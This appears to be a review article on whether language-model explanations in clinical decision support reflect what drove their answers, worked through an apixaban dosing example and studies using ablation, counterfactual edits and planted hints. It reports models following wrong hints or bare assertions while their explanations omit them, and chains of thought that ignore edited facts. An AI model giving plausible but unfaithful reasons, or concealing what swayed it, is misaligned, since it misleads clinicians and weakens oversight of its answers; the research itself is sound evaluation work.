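# Language-model explanations in clinical decision support: requirements for consistency, grounding and evidence

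## What is a model's explanation in clinical decision support, and what is it for?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice on diagnosis, prevention or treatment. Older systems run on hand-written rules. For example, a prescribing system shows an alert when a new order conflicts with the patient's allergies. Clinicians now also enter questions or cases into large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text and generate text in response. They get back advice, usually with reasons and often with references. The reasons given in the output for a model's answer, with or without citations, are its explanation, or rationale.

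When decision support software uses hand-written rules, it can display the rule that triggered an alert, so the reader sees exactly what produced it. A language model has no such rule to display. It writes its reasons by the same process as its answer, and that process doesn't guarantee that the reasons describe how the model reached the answer.

### How a model produces an answer and its reasons

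A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each time computing which token is likely to come next. Developers first train it on a vast body of text. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of reasoning in medical language models, describes two further stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example questions paired with correct answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several replies to the same question, a small second network learns to predict their preferences, and training then shifts the model towards replies that this network scores highly. People comparing two explanations can tell which one convinces them but not which one matches the computation inside the model, so this stage favours convincing reasons whether or not they are true.

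The explanation takes one of three forms, and many products mix them:

- **A written rationale** follows the answer: "2.5 mg twice daily, since the patient is over 80 and weighs under 60 kg." The answer already stands when the model writes this sentence, so the sentence cannot have helped to produce it.
- **A chain of thought** is step-by-step reasoning that the model writes out before or with its answer. It began as a prompting technique, and developers now train some models to reason at length this way. Earlier steps feed into the computation of later ones, so they can influence the answer, though some of them may be wrong.
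- **Citations to retrieved sources** come from retrieval-augmented generation, a design in which the model first fetches documents and then answers from them. OpenEvidence, a widely used American platform for clinicians, works this way on a curated set of sources, according to the systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*.

A chain of thought looks most like a record of the model at work, and researchers often treat it as one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought. In 21.7% of them, the central claims depended on the chain being a true account of the model's workings. The share was higher among the medical papers, at 14 of 35 (40%), though that sample is small.

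Barez and colleagues give a structural reason for doubt. These models compute through many components in parallel, while a text can give only one account, in sequence. They cite an analysis of the internal workings of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When researchers asked how it had reached the sum, its explanation was the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. The sum was correct and the school method is sound, but the explanation left out the lookup.

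### Who uses these tools, and under what conditions

The first large study of such use, published in *JAMA* on 15 October 2026, covered about 950,000 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners in the United States who used OpenEvidence. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that the platform's monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Just over half of the questions were about clinical decisions, and only 13.9% were about diagnosis. The study did not check whether the answers were right. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) notes that three of the study's authors came from OpenEvidence.

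Surveys of physicians show a similar rise. In early 2026, 39% of respondents to the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) used AI to summarize research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024. More than 80% of physicians use AI according to the same survey, but that figure includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The share with at least one AI application in their practice was 72%.

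Explanations have to meet high demands in medicine, first because clinicians have little time to read them. Joel Gordon, a family physician and chief medical information officer at UW Health, compared the length of today's patient chart to that of *Moby Dick*, as quoted in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Doctors are embracing AI, with reservations*. Emergency physicians have minutes to read one. They also ask OpenEvidence the highest share of questions outside their own field, 88%, compared with 35% in the lowest specialty, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some of that reflects the breadth of emergency work, but clinicians are less likely to notice that a reason is wrong when it is outside their field.

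The evidence also changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves an official label for each prescription drug. FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for apixaban, a drug against blood clots, lists several major changes from April 2025, including a new use in children and revised text on dosing and bleeding. A model whose training text ends before that date will lack these changes unless it retrieves the current label. Mistakes with apixaban are serious because the drug can cause fatal bleeding and stopping it early raises the risk of a clot.

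A professional signs the order and remains responsible for it, whatever the software recommends. When the American Medical Association asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions that would increase their trust in AI, they put clear liability rules first. US law builds on this responsibility. It exempts some decision support from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis of a recommendation (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026).

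### What an explanation is for

The most immediate use of an explanation is to help the clinician check the model's advice. If the model recommends a dose "because of age and weight", the clinician can check those two numbers in the chart instead of working out the whole decision again, as they would have to with the dose alone. But a clinician can also accept a fluent explanation instead of checking. A convincing explanation may well increase automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking.

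An explanation can also justify the decision in the patient's record. The next doctor or pharmacist, or a court, may want to know why the patient received half the usual dose. Once a clinician has adopted the reasons and written them down, they are the clinician's own and have to be medically sound and true of the patient. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether they also determined the model's output.

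A hospital may audit a system after an incident, or before a wider rollout, to find out why it gave certain advice and whether it will do the same for other patients. The hospital may want to build an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Explanations can serve as evidence in this argument only if they report what determined the output. The hospital also needs a record of them. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) observes that doctors often adopt these tools without going through their hospital's IT department. The hospital may then have no copy of what the model wrote.

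### Five properties that are easy to confuse

People call an explanation "good" for different reasons. The table lists five of them and where to look to verify each.

| Property | Question | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Does a competent reader find the explanation convincing, whether or not it is true? | The text itself |
| Faithful | Does it name what in fact determined the model's answer? | The model's behaviour when its input changes, or its internal workings |
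| Supported by sources | Does the cited source say what the statement attributes to it? | The source |
| Applicable | Does the evidence hold for this patient, setting and jurisdiction? | The source and the patient's record |
| Stable | Do the answer and reasons stay the same when someone repeats or rewords the question without clinical change? | Repeated runs |

Grounding is the link between a statement and an identifiable source, either published evidence or the patient's record. Citation support, or support by sources, is whether the source actually supports the statement when someone checks it. Certainty of evidence is how confident one can be in an estimated effect, and reviewers commonly grade it high, moderate, low or very low.

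A single prescription is enough to pull the five properties apart. Doctors give apixaban to patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, to lower their risk of stroke. Dose lookups like this are routine work for the new tools. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programs at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, told Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, that he uses OpenEvidence for "a simple evidence lookup, like a drug dose". The FDA label sets the usual dose in atrial fibrillation at 5 mg twice daily. It halves the dose to 2.5 mg when at least two of three criteria hold:

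- age of 80 years or more
- body weight of 60 kg or less
- serum creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more (creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly)

Suppose a patient with atrial fibrillation is 82, weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL. The patient's age and weight meet the criteria for a dose of 2.5 mg. If a model recommends 2.5 mg "because of kidney function", the dose is right but the explanation is wrong, because the patient's creatinine is below the rule's threshold.

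The reason is still plausible. The Cockcroft–Gault formula, a standard estimate of kidney function from age, weight and creatinine, gives about 42 mL per minute if the patient is a man and 36 if a woman, compared with roughly 100 or more in a healthy young adult. So the patient's kidneys are weaker than they once were, and a hurried reader would probably accept the sentence. But the label's kidney criterion is the creatinine level, not this estimate. The Australian product information, MedsInfo's *Eliquis PI*, also states that mild or moderate kidney impairment requires no dose adjustment.

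A wrong reason can do harm even when the dose is right. A clinician who accepted a creatinine of 1.1 as grounds for halving the dose would also give 2.5 mg to a 70-year-old who weighs 85 kg and has the same creatinine. That patient meets none of the criteria for the lower dose and needs 5 mg, and would still need 5 mg with a creatinine of 1.6, because one criterion is not enough. The original patient could also be harmed. A careful clinician who checks the stated reason might see that 1.1 is below 1.5 and "correct" the dose to 5 mg, twice the recommended amount of a drug that can cause fatal bleeding.

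Next, suppose the model names age and weight and cites the label accurately. The label then supports the claim, but the claim may still not apply to the patient. The label gives the two-of-three rule for atrial fibrillation only. If the same patient has a clot in a deep vein of the leg, the treatment dose is 10 mg twice daily for seven days and then 5 mg twice daily, with no reduction for age and weight. The patient's other drugs also matter, because someone already taking 2.5 mg should avoid combining apixaban with certain medicines that raise its level in the blood, such as the antifungal itraconazole.

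The answer can also depend on the jurisdiction. The Australian document has the same dosing rule, with the creatinine threshold in other units (133 µmol/L), but it rules out apixaban when kidney function falls below 25 mL per minute. The US label lists only active bleeding and severe hypersensitivity as contraindications. According to the French-language commentary *OpenEvidence* (2026), the editorial that accompanied the *JAMA* study made the general point that a reference does not guarantee that the model has read the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient.

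To test stability, one could restate the patient's weight as 128 pounds and the creatinine as 97 µmol/L. Only the units have changed, so the dose and the reasons should stay the same. If the dose stays at 2.5 mg but the stated reason changes from age and weight to kidney function, the clinician no longer knows which numbers to check. A stable explanation can still be unsound, since a model could wrongly cite kidney function every time.

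Faithfulness is the hardest of the five to judge from the text alone. Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined to produce the answer. It need not list every internal computation. If the creatinine value led the model to choose the lower dose, "because of kidney function" could be a faithful report of a bad rule. That report would be useful because it would warn the hospital about the 70-year-old. If the model instead responded to age and weight, and mentioned the kidneys only because texts on dose reduction so often do, the explanation would be unfaithful even though the decision was sound.

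The reverse case is more worrying. A model's explanation might cite age and weight, quote the label correctly and fit the patient in every respect, even though the model halves the dose for anyone over 80. The model would then give too low a dose to an 82-year-old who weighs 75 kg and has normal creatinine, and the first explanation would not have revealed this.

For a single prescription, it largely doesn't matter whether the explanation reflects what determined the model's answer, as long as the dose, the source and the fit to the patient all check out. But a hospital that approves a system because its explanations read well is relying on them for patients it has not yet seen. Finding out which information affects the model's answer requires changing the input. The simplest way is ablation, which means removing one piece of information to see whether the answer changes. If the creatinine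 value is deleted and the model still recommends 2.5 mg, that value probably did not determine the dose.

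## Do the clinical facts a model cites drive its answer?

Researchers test a model's explanations by editing patient cases, for example by deleting a creatinine value. They then ask the model the same question again and check whether its answer and stated reasons change. This method needs no access to the model's internal workings, so a hospital could use it on a commercial product.

An explanation can fail such a test in two ways. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which leave out a fact that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite a fact that had no effect. In the apixaban example, "because of kidney function" is unsound if the creatinine value had no effect on the dose, and also incomplete if the patient's age did. In that case, a clinician relying on the explanation would check the creatinine value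 without knowing that age had affected the dose.

### Measuring the effect of each fact

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turned this comparison into a score. They took 30 patient cases from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions, and tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four steps:

1. A helper model lists the separate facts in the case, such as age, vital signs and test results.
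2. The helper rewrites the case once for each fact, removing that fact and keeping the rest.
3. The model under test answers each version 50 times and gives its reasons, because its answers vary from one run to the next.
4. The researchers compare how much each removal shifts the answers with how often the explanations present that fact as an influence.

They measure the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. If *p* is the probability of an answer on the original case and *q* its probability on the edited case, the effect of the removed fact is the sum of *q* × ln(*q*/*p*) over all the answer options, which is zero when the removal changes nothing. If a model chose one option 90% of the time before the removal and 60% after it, and the same second option the rest of the time, the effect would be about 0.31.

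The faithfulness score is the correlation between each fact's effect on the answer and how often the explanations mention it. A score of 1 would mean that the explanations mention facts in line with their influence, and 0 would mean no linear relation. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. With only 30 cases, the scores are too uncertain to rank the models (the 90% interval for Claude runs from 0.01 to 0.59), but they suggest that all three models' explanations only loosely reflected what influenced their answers.

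One case shows what a low score can mean. A 19-year-old woman with anorexia collapses at cheerleading practice, arrives at hospital with low blood pressure and a slow pulse, and refuses fluids and meals. The question asks for the best long-term treatment. The fact that most influenced Claude's answer was that she was alert and oriented on arrival (effect 0.32). Its explanations never mentioned this, but almost always mentioned her vital signs (0.07) and her refusal of treatment (0.10). A clinician who relied on those explanations to check the answer would have missed the fact that influenced it most.

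### Editing both the question and the reasoning

When a model writes out a chain of thought, researchers can edit the chain as well as the case to test what affects the answer. Barez and colleagues reason that if replacing a step with its logical negation leaves the answer unchanged, the step is irrelevant to that answer.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, made both sorts of edit, with 17 kinds applied to the chain and 13 to the question. They tested 14 models on 200 questions from each of four medical benchmarks: MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical part of MMLU. The study used about 364,000 model responses, including those from some non-medical checks.

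Their main measure is the Chain-Decoupling Rate, the share of clinically meaningful edits after which the reasoning text doesn't register the edit and the answer doesn't change. Three families of edit to the question count towards it:

- changing the patient's age or sex
- negating a finding, for example turning "reports" into "does not report"
- reversing a word for severity or course, such as "mild" to "severe"

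An edit counts as registered if the model's reasoning mentions the new wording or, for a negation, contains any negative phrase. Xu and colleagues could calculate the share of edits registered for 11 models with openly available weights, over 10,615 edits. They could not do so for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 because they had stored only those models' answers to the edited questions, not the reasoning.

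| | Answer stays the same | Answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning registers the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning does not register the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The Chain-Decoupling Rate is therefore 72.9%. Nine of the 11 models fall between 68.1% and 95.9%, while a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 is at 50.9% and Meditron-7B is at 25.6%. A low rate isn't necessarily a good sign. More than half of the time, Meditron-7B changed its answer without registering the edit, and its accuracy on the unedited questions was 24%, no better than guessing. Some high rates are due to short chains. BioMistral-7B and OpenBioLLM-8B wrote about 21 words per chain, against roughly 160 for the panel, which left little room to register an edit. Without these two models, the overall rate is 68.5%.

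Xu and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. The options are acetazolamide, dexamethasone, digoxin and diltiazem. Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide, and its reasoning identified the condition as acute mountain sickness. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic". Chronic mountain sickness is a different disease, in which people who have lived at high altitude for years develop too many red blood cells. The model's new reasoning still equated mountain sickness with "acute mountain sickness (AMS)", discussed the treatment of AMS, and chose acetazolamide again.

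Editing the chain gave a similar result. The researchers cut the chain short, deleted a step, changed a number, inserted an irrelevant note or swapped two steps, and then had the model continue from the edited text. Across the 14 models, the median change in accuracy was about zero, and the largest loss was 4.1 percentage points. When nine of the open models were asked to answer directly, without a chain, median accuracy was 0.4 points higher.

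However, the chain can influence answers even when accuracy is stable, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right can cancel out. Cutting the chain short changed 30% of Mistral-7B's answers and 26% of Llama-3.1-8B's, although damage to the chain moved the average accuracy of both by less than two points. Both models also still had the full question and could solve it again from scratch. The edit that changed a number chose it at random, so it may have altered only a step number.

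Xu and colleagues call the chains "decorative", meaning that the text does not drive the final answer. This is a weaker claim than saying the chains are unfaithful. A decorative chain might still correctly describe what the model did, or help a reader check the answer.

### What an unchanged answer can show

A good model should keep its answer when an edit doesn't change the correct one. Two board-certified clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions, and for 98.5% of those questions neither thought the correct answer had clearly changed. That models mostly kept their answers therefore proves little about whether the cited facts drive those answers. In the mountain sickness example, acetazolamide is still a defensible choice after the edit, since doctors have also tried it for the chronic disease.

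The 98.5% figure is less firm than it sounds because it includes questions that a clinician marked as ambiguous. Both clinicians were satisfied that the answer hadn't changed for only 60.4% of the questions. The stricter clinician judged 26.9% of the edited questions medically invalid and another 36.5% borderline. If a question is incoherent, a model's failure to respond to it isn't clearly an error.

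The evidence against the chains is therefore reasoning that ignores the edit, but the Chain-Decoupling Rate doesn't distinguish reasoning that contradicts the question from reasoning that leaves out an irrelevant fact. In the mountain sickness example, the reasoning contradicts the question, which is good evidence that the text doesn't reflect the case. But if a question asks which nerve a wrist fracture has damaged, and the edit changes the patient's age from 40 to 75, a sound reasoner would neither use nor mention the age, because it is irrelevant. The Chain-Decoupling Rate counts this outcome against the explanation, whereas the measure that Matton and colleagues use counts it in the explanation's favour.

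This affects how to read the 72.9% figure, because age and sex edits were common. Negation edits were possible in about 10% of questions and severity edits in 14%, which implies that more than half of the 10,615 edits altered only age or sex. To check whether word matching had missed reasoning that used the new fact without repeating it, Xu and colleagues had another language model judge the chains by meaning, and the rate was 74.3%. This rules out that error, but it doesn't distinguish reasoning that omits an irrelevant fact from reasoning that contradicts a relevant one. The 72.9% is therefore better read as an upper limit on how often these models reasoned about the wrong case than as an estimate.

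The same study also found evidence that answers do depend on the case. Deleting one random sentence from the question changed between 33% and 72% of answers, depending on the model. Some of these changes reflect sensitivity to any edit, since adding an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the patient's coffee drinking, also changed many answers. Qwen2.5-14B, the largest of the open models, changed 34% of its answers after a deletion and 19% after an irrelevant addition. Without a harmless edit for comparison, someone running an ablation test would attribute the whole 34% to the missing facts.

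### Newer models, and edits that change the right answer

The 11 models used to measure the Chain-Decoupling Rate are small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and most date from 2023 or 2024. Two studies from 2026 include much stronger models. Their design is also cleaner because the edit changes the correct answer, so a model that keeps its original answer is wrong.

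Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, tested 28 models. They used published drug-safety rules to write linked questions in which one patient fact decides whether a rule applies. Mean accuracy was 63.6% on ordinary questions with a fixed patient and 45.1% on questions with a changed fact, and all 28 models did worse on the changed-fact questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered both questions of a pair correctly only 48.3% of the time, compared with 29.2% for GPT-5.2 and 21.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

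Most models were worse at dropping a warning that no longer applied (37.1% correct) than at raising one that did (57.7%). Hou and colleagues found that when models wrongly kept a warning, they mentioned the changed fact in 85.6% of responses and kept the same choice of drug in 69.8%.

In one example, the rule is to reduce the dose of immediate-release tramadol, an opioid painkiller, in older adults whose creatinine clearance is below 30 mL per minute. The patient is 73 and has a clearance of 52 mL per minute, so the rule doesn't apply. The explanation from Lingshu-32B, a medical model, cited the patient's clearance and identified "None of the above" as the right option. But it then cited the general risk that tramadol accumulates when the kidneys are impaired, and the model chose tramadol.

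In the mountain sickness example the reasoning missed the edit, whereas here it included the edit but the answer didn't follow from it. This second failure is arguably more dangerous for a busy reader, who would see the correct clearance in the text and assume the model had used it. Hou and colleagues pooled the 85.6% over all the models, so it isn't clear how often the strongest ones fail like this.

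Strong models also miss decisive findings altogether. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of cases in which the second case keeps most of the first but replaces the findings that separate two competing diagnoses. Language models produced the edits, and physicians accepted 96.1% of the 1,500 pairs they reviewed. In over 35% of the cases GPT-5 misdiagnosed, it had completely ignored the distinguishing findings. The model families tested in both studies now have newer versions, and these figures may not hold for them.

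### When several facts are each unnecessary

Removing one fact at a time can miss facts that influenced the answer, and better models don't fix this flaw. The apixaban label recommends 2.5 mg for patients who meet at least two of its three criteria. Suppose the 82-year-old patient had a creatinine of 1.7 mg/dL and so met all three. A model that follows the label recommends 2.5 mg and cites age, weight and creatinine. Deleting any one of these facts still leaves two criteria met, so the recommendation doesn't change. By this test, none of the three facts affected the answer, although the model used the right rule and reported it correctly.

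A bad model can even do better on this test. Suppose another model halves the dose for everyone over 80 and gives the same three reasons. The table shows what each model would recommend when different facts are left in the case, assuming both treat a missing fact as an unmet criterion.

| Facts left in the case | Model that follows the label | Model that halves the dose for anyone over 80 |
|---|---|---|
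| Age, weight, creatinine | 2.5 mg | 2.5 mg |
| Weight, creatinine | 2.5 mg | 5 mg |
| Age, creatinine | 2.5 mg | 2.5 mg |
| Age, weight | 2.5 mg | 2.5 mg |
| Age only | 5 mg | 2.5 mg |
| Weight only | 5 mg | 5 mg |
| Creatinine only | 5 mg | 5 mg |
| None | 5 mg | 5 mg |

When stated reasons are deleted one at a time, one of the bad model's three reasons affects its answer and none of the good model's do. A hospital that used this score to choose between them would choose the bad model.

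Redundancy of this kind is normal in medicine, where a diagnosis often rests on several findings that point the same way. A low score from deleting one fact at a time is therefore weaker evidence that the cited facts didn't matter. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) removed cited concepts one at a time and found that only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer, but some of the other concepts may have mattered in combination. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when facts are correlated. In one of their heart attack cases, the helper model listed the same chest pain, sweating and nausea twice, once as the reason for the visit and once as the symptoms.

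The problem also arises outside medicine and with methods other than written explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a simple system in which two internal components each copy the input, and the output is on if either component is on. Switching off one component doesn't change the output, so this test can't show which component produced it. Switching on one component while the input is off turns the output on, which shows that the component is enough by itself.

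### Removing facts in combination

The solution is to remove facts together. In the table, when only the age is left, the model that follows the label returns to 5 mg, while the other stays at 2.5 mg.

Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, do this systematically. They show a model every possible subset of the selected facts in a case and measure how strongly it prefers a diagnosis over the closest rival. From these preferences they calculate how much each group of facts contributes beyond its members and smaller groupings. For a set of facts *S*, with *v*(*T*) as the model's preference when it sees only the subset *T*, the interaction is

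*I*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*|−|*T*|) *v*(*T*), summed over all subsets *T* of *S*.

To apply the formula to the apixaban example, let *v* be 1 when the model recommends 2.5 mg and 0 when it recommends 5 mg. For the model that follows the label, each fact alone has an interaction of 0, and each pair has 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. All three together have 1 − 3 + 0 − 0 = −2. The negative number reflects redundancy, since any two facts are enough to lower the dose. For the model that halves the dose for anyone over 80, age alone has an interaction of 1 and all other interactions are 0, so the formula distinguishes the two rules.

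Liao and colleagues tested five small open models on eight facts from each of 500 diagnostic cases, taking the facts singly and in groups of up to three. Testing facts singly recovered only 18.0% of the interaction strength found with groups of up to three. Adding pairs raised this to 45.6%. Five medical reviewers then examined 130 of the interactions and judged 111 clinically valid and 11 invalid. In one of the invalid interactions, the absence of recent travel made the model favour a diagnosis of asthma attack. Single-fact testing found none of the 11, and testing pairs found four. The comparison somewhat favours the three-fact test, because the reviewers drew their sample from its output.

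The main obstacle is the number of times a tester has to run the model. A case with eight facts has 256 versions, and one with 20 facts has more than a million. Testing groups of no more than three facts reduces the 20-fact case to 1,351 versions, which is feasible for a sample of cases but not for every question a clinician asks. Liao and colleagues read the model's preference from the probabilities it assigned to the answer options. If a commercial product doesn't reveal these probabilities, a tester has to run each version many times to estimate that preference.

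A test that takes less compute deletes everything the model cites at once. *SAE-Audit* (2026) applied it to predictions of whether a clinical trial would be completed. The models had to quote up to five passages from the trial's protocol as evidence, which the researchers then deleted. For 37% of the protocols, DeepSeek-V4-Flash returned exactly the same probability after the deletion. Redundancy among the quoted passages can't explain this, because all of them had been deleted, but other passages may have carried the same information. The researchers also ran the opposite test, keeping only the cited passages, and compared both tests with deleting or keeping random passages of the same number and length.

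The result also depends on how the tester removes a fact. A careful model might respond to a missing creatinine by asking for it, which is good practice, but a simple test would record the request as a changed answer. When Liao and colleagues replaced deleted facts with the words "not specified", the number of suspicious interactions per case fell from 1.38 to 0.15 for BioMistral-7B, but only from 2.38 to 2.17 for Qwen2.5-7B. For a dose rule, the tester should instead substitute a value on the other side of the threshold, such as a creatinine of 1.0, so that the edited case is still complete and has a known correct dose. The tester also has to change anything in the chart that depends on the old value, such as an estimate of kidney function, because the model could still infer the old value from it.

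Removal can also limit which facts a model uses while it answers. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* describes a method that makes the answer depend only on the facts cited as reasons in the explanation, so uncited facts can't influence it. The method improved faithfulness on two datasets, but it doesn't address cited facts that have no effect. It could also make an answer worse. For example, a model might recommend 2.5 mg for the original apixaban patient, whose creatinine is 1.1, "because of kidney function". If the model had to answer from the creatinine alone, the label's rule would lead it to 5 mg. The explanation would then match the answer, but the patient would get twice the recommended dose.

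## Do explanations disclose what else swayed the model?

An answer can also depend on things other than the patient's clinical facts. Suppose a doctor describes the 82-year-old apixaban patient, who weighs 58 kg and should get 2.5 mg, and adds, "I'm planning to give 5 mg." The model recommends 5 mg "because creatinine is below 1.5 mg/dL". The creatinine value is correct, but the explanation omits the doctor's remark, which may have decided the dose. A line in an old note or the order of options in a list could have the same effect.

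To test for such influences, researchers ask the model a question twice, the second time with an influence added, such as a line naming a wrong option. If the answer changes to that option, they check whether the explanation mentions the line. Because the line is the only difference, a consistent shift towards the named option must come from it. This avoids the main difficulty with ablation, which is that other facts can make up for the one removed.

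The method began outside medicine. Barez and colleagues describe an early experiment in which the correct option was always in the same position in the prompt's example questions. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Later models disclosed such influences somewhat more often. When researchers put an answer in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another experiment, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, so the rate depends heavily on the set-up.

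### Hints and answer positions in medical questions

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran three such tests on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, using the same 100 MedQA questions for each. For the hint test, they added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" and asked for an answer with two to four sentences of reasoning.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
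|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Answers that match the wrong hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Explanations that mention the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

When the hint was correct, accuracy rose to 99% or 100% and no explanation mentioned the hint. Claude followed wrong hints 80% of the time whether or not its explanation mentioned them. Readers can therefore treat a mention as a warning, but not as evidence that the model weighed the hint critically.

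The researchers searched for phrases such as "based on the hint", which could miss subtler mentions. It's also debatable whether following the hint is a medical error, since a hint that flatly names an answer as correct reads almost like an instruction. Not mentioning the hint is harder to excuse, because a reader who saw only the explanation would find clinical reasons for a wrong answer and no sign of where the answer came from.

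Answer position had much less effect. The researchers showed each model three solved examples with the correct answer always at B, followed by a new question. When the new question's correct answer was elsewhere, the models picked B only 1% or 2% of the time. No explanation mentioned position, but position had little influence to disclose. However, Gemini was right on 80% of the questions when the correct answer was at B and on 97% when it was elsewhere. That could mean Gemini tended to avoid B, which a measure of shifts towards B would miss.

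For the removal test, each model gave up to five reasoning steps and supported each one with an exact quotation from the question. Afolabi and colleagues then blanked out one quotation at a time. Only 10% to 12% of the removals changed the answer, partly because the questions repeat information. In their published example, they blank out "recurrent bacterial infections" in the case of a six-month-old boy, but the next sentence still mentions his repeated hospital stays for bacterial infections.

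Afolabi and colleagues also argue that removals helped more often than they harmed, and take this as likely evidence of unfaithful reasoning. When ChatGPT's original answer was wrong, a removal corrected it 31% of the time, and when the original was right, a removal spoiled it 5% of the time. But ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers and 92 right ones. In total, removals spoiled more answers than they corrected, and the average accuracy of all three models fell by two to eight percentage points. The hint test is by far the strongest of the three pieces of evidence.

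Afolabi and colleagues also asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate the models' answers to 30 questions from r/AskDocs, a public medical forum. The raters didn't know which model had written each answer. Physicians rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy, completeness and appropriate urgency, and lowest for potential harm, whereas laypeople rated all three models about equally well. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete. For Gemini, laypeople's trust rose with physicians' accuracy ratings.

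Both panels were small, and agreement within each was moderate (about 0.5, where 1 is perfect). The ratings also can't show whether the explanations were faithful, because the prompts contained no planted hints, and criteria such as logical consistency and medical accuracy assess whether the text is plausible and sound.

### Accuracy and resistance to hints

In *MedOmni-45°*, Ji, Guo and colleagues tested whether more accurate models are better at resisting misleading hints. They put 1,804 medical questions to seven models from 2024 and 2025. The seven types of hint included a user's suggestion, a supposed guideline, a highlighted option and a reminder of the model's own previous answer. Each type appeared in two versions of each question, pointing to a different option each time, so every question had 14 hinted versions plus one without a hint.

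The study measured each model's accuracy without hints, how often it avoided switching to a hinted option, and how often its chain of thought acknowledged the hint when it did switch. It combined the last two measures in a weighted sum, called a safety score, and plotted this against accuracy, with a 45° line representing a balance between the two. QwQ-32B, an open model trained to reason at length, came closest to that line, at 43.81°. It acknowledged hints up to 84% of the time but had the lowest accuracy, 78.2%. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 82.8%, and acknowledged hints only 20% to 30% of the time.

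Ji and colleagues conclude that there is a universal trade-off between performance and safety, with a correlation of –0.53. The evidence is thin, because the models' accuracy differs by less than five points and seven unrelated pairs of scores would produce a correlation this strong by chance more than one time in five. The two closed models, GPT-4o and o4-mini-high, also resisted hints about 10 points better than the open ones, so the trade-off isn't simply between accuracy and resistance. GPT-4o was instead weak at acknowledging the hints it followed.

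How often chains of thought acknowledged a hint also depended on the type of hint. Reminders of a previous answer and hints embedded in structured data rarely changed the final answer, but chains of thought acknowledged each less than 10% of the time on average. A hospital that tested only one type of hint could therefore get a misleadingly good result.

### Misleading remarks and hidden reasoning

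Misleading information in a real chart is rarely marked as such. A doctor may record a wrong diagnosis, and colleagues may copy it from one progress note to the next until it reads like established history. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared two kinds of misleading remark on 8,627 questions: a fabricated clinical claim supporting a wrong option, and a simple assertion that the same option was correct.

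The study tested GPT-5.4 and two open models, gpt-oss-120b and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. For a subset of 1,153 questions, it checked whether the models mentioned the remark.

| | DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the wrong answer after fabricated evidence | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Gave the wrong answer after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
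| Response mentions the fabricated evidence | 90% | 46% | 48% |
| Response mentions the bare assertion | 27% | 7% | 13% |

The bare assertion swayed every model more than the fabricated evidence did, and the responses mentioned it less often. Some of the responses that didn't mention the assertion weren't swayed by it either, so the omission was harmless. But 61% of the GPT-5.4 responses that didn't mention the assertion gave the asserted wrong answer, compared with 2% of those that didn't mention the fabricated evidence. About half of all GPT-5.4 responses in the assertion test therefore gave the asserted wrong answer without mentioning the assertion.

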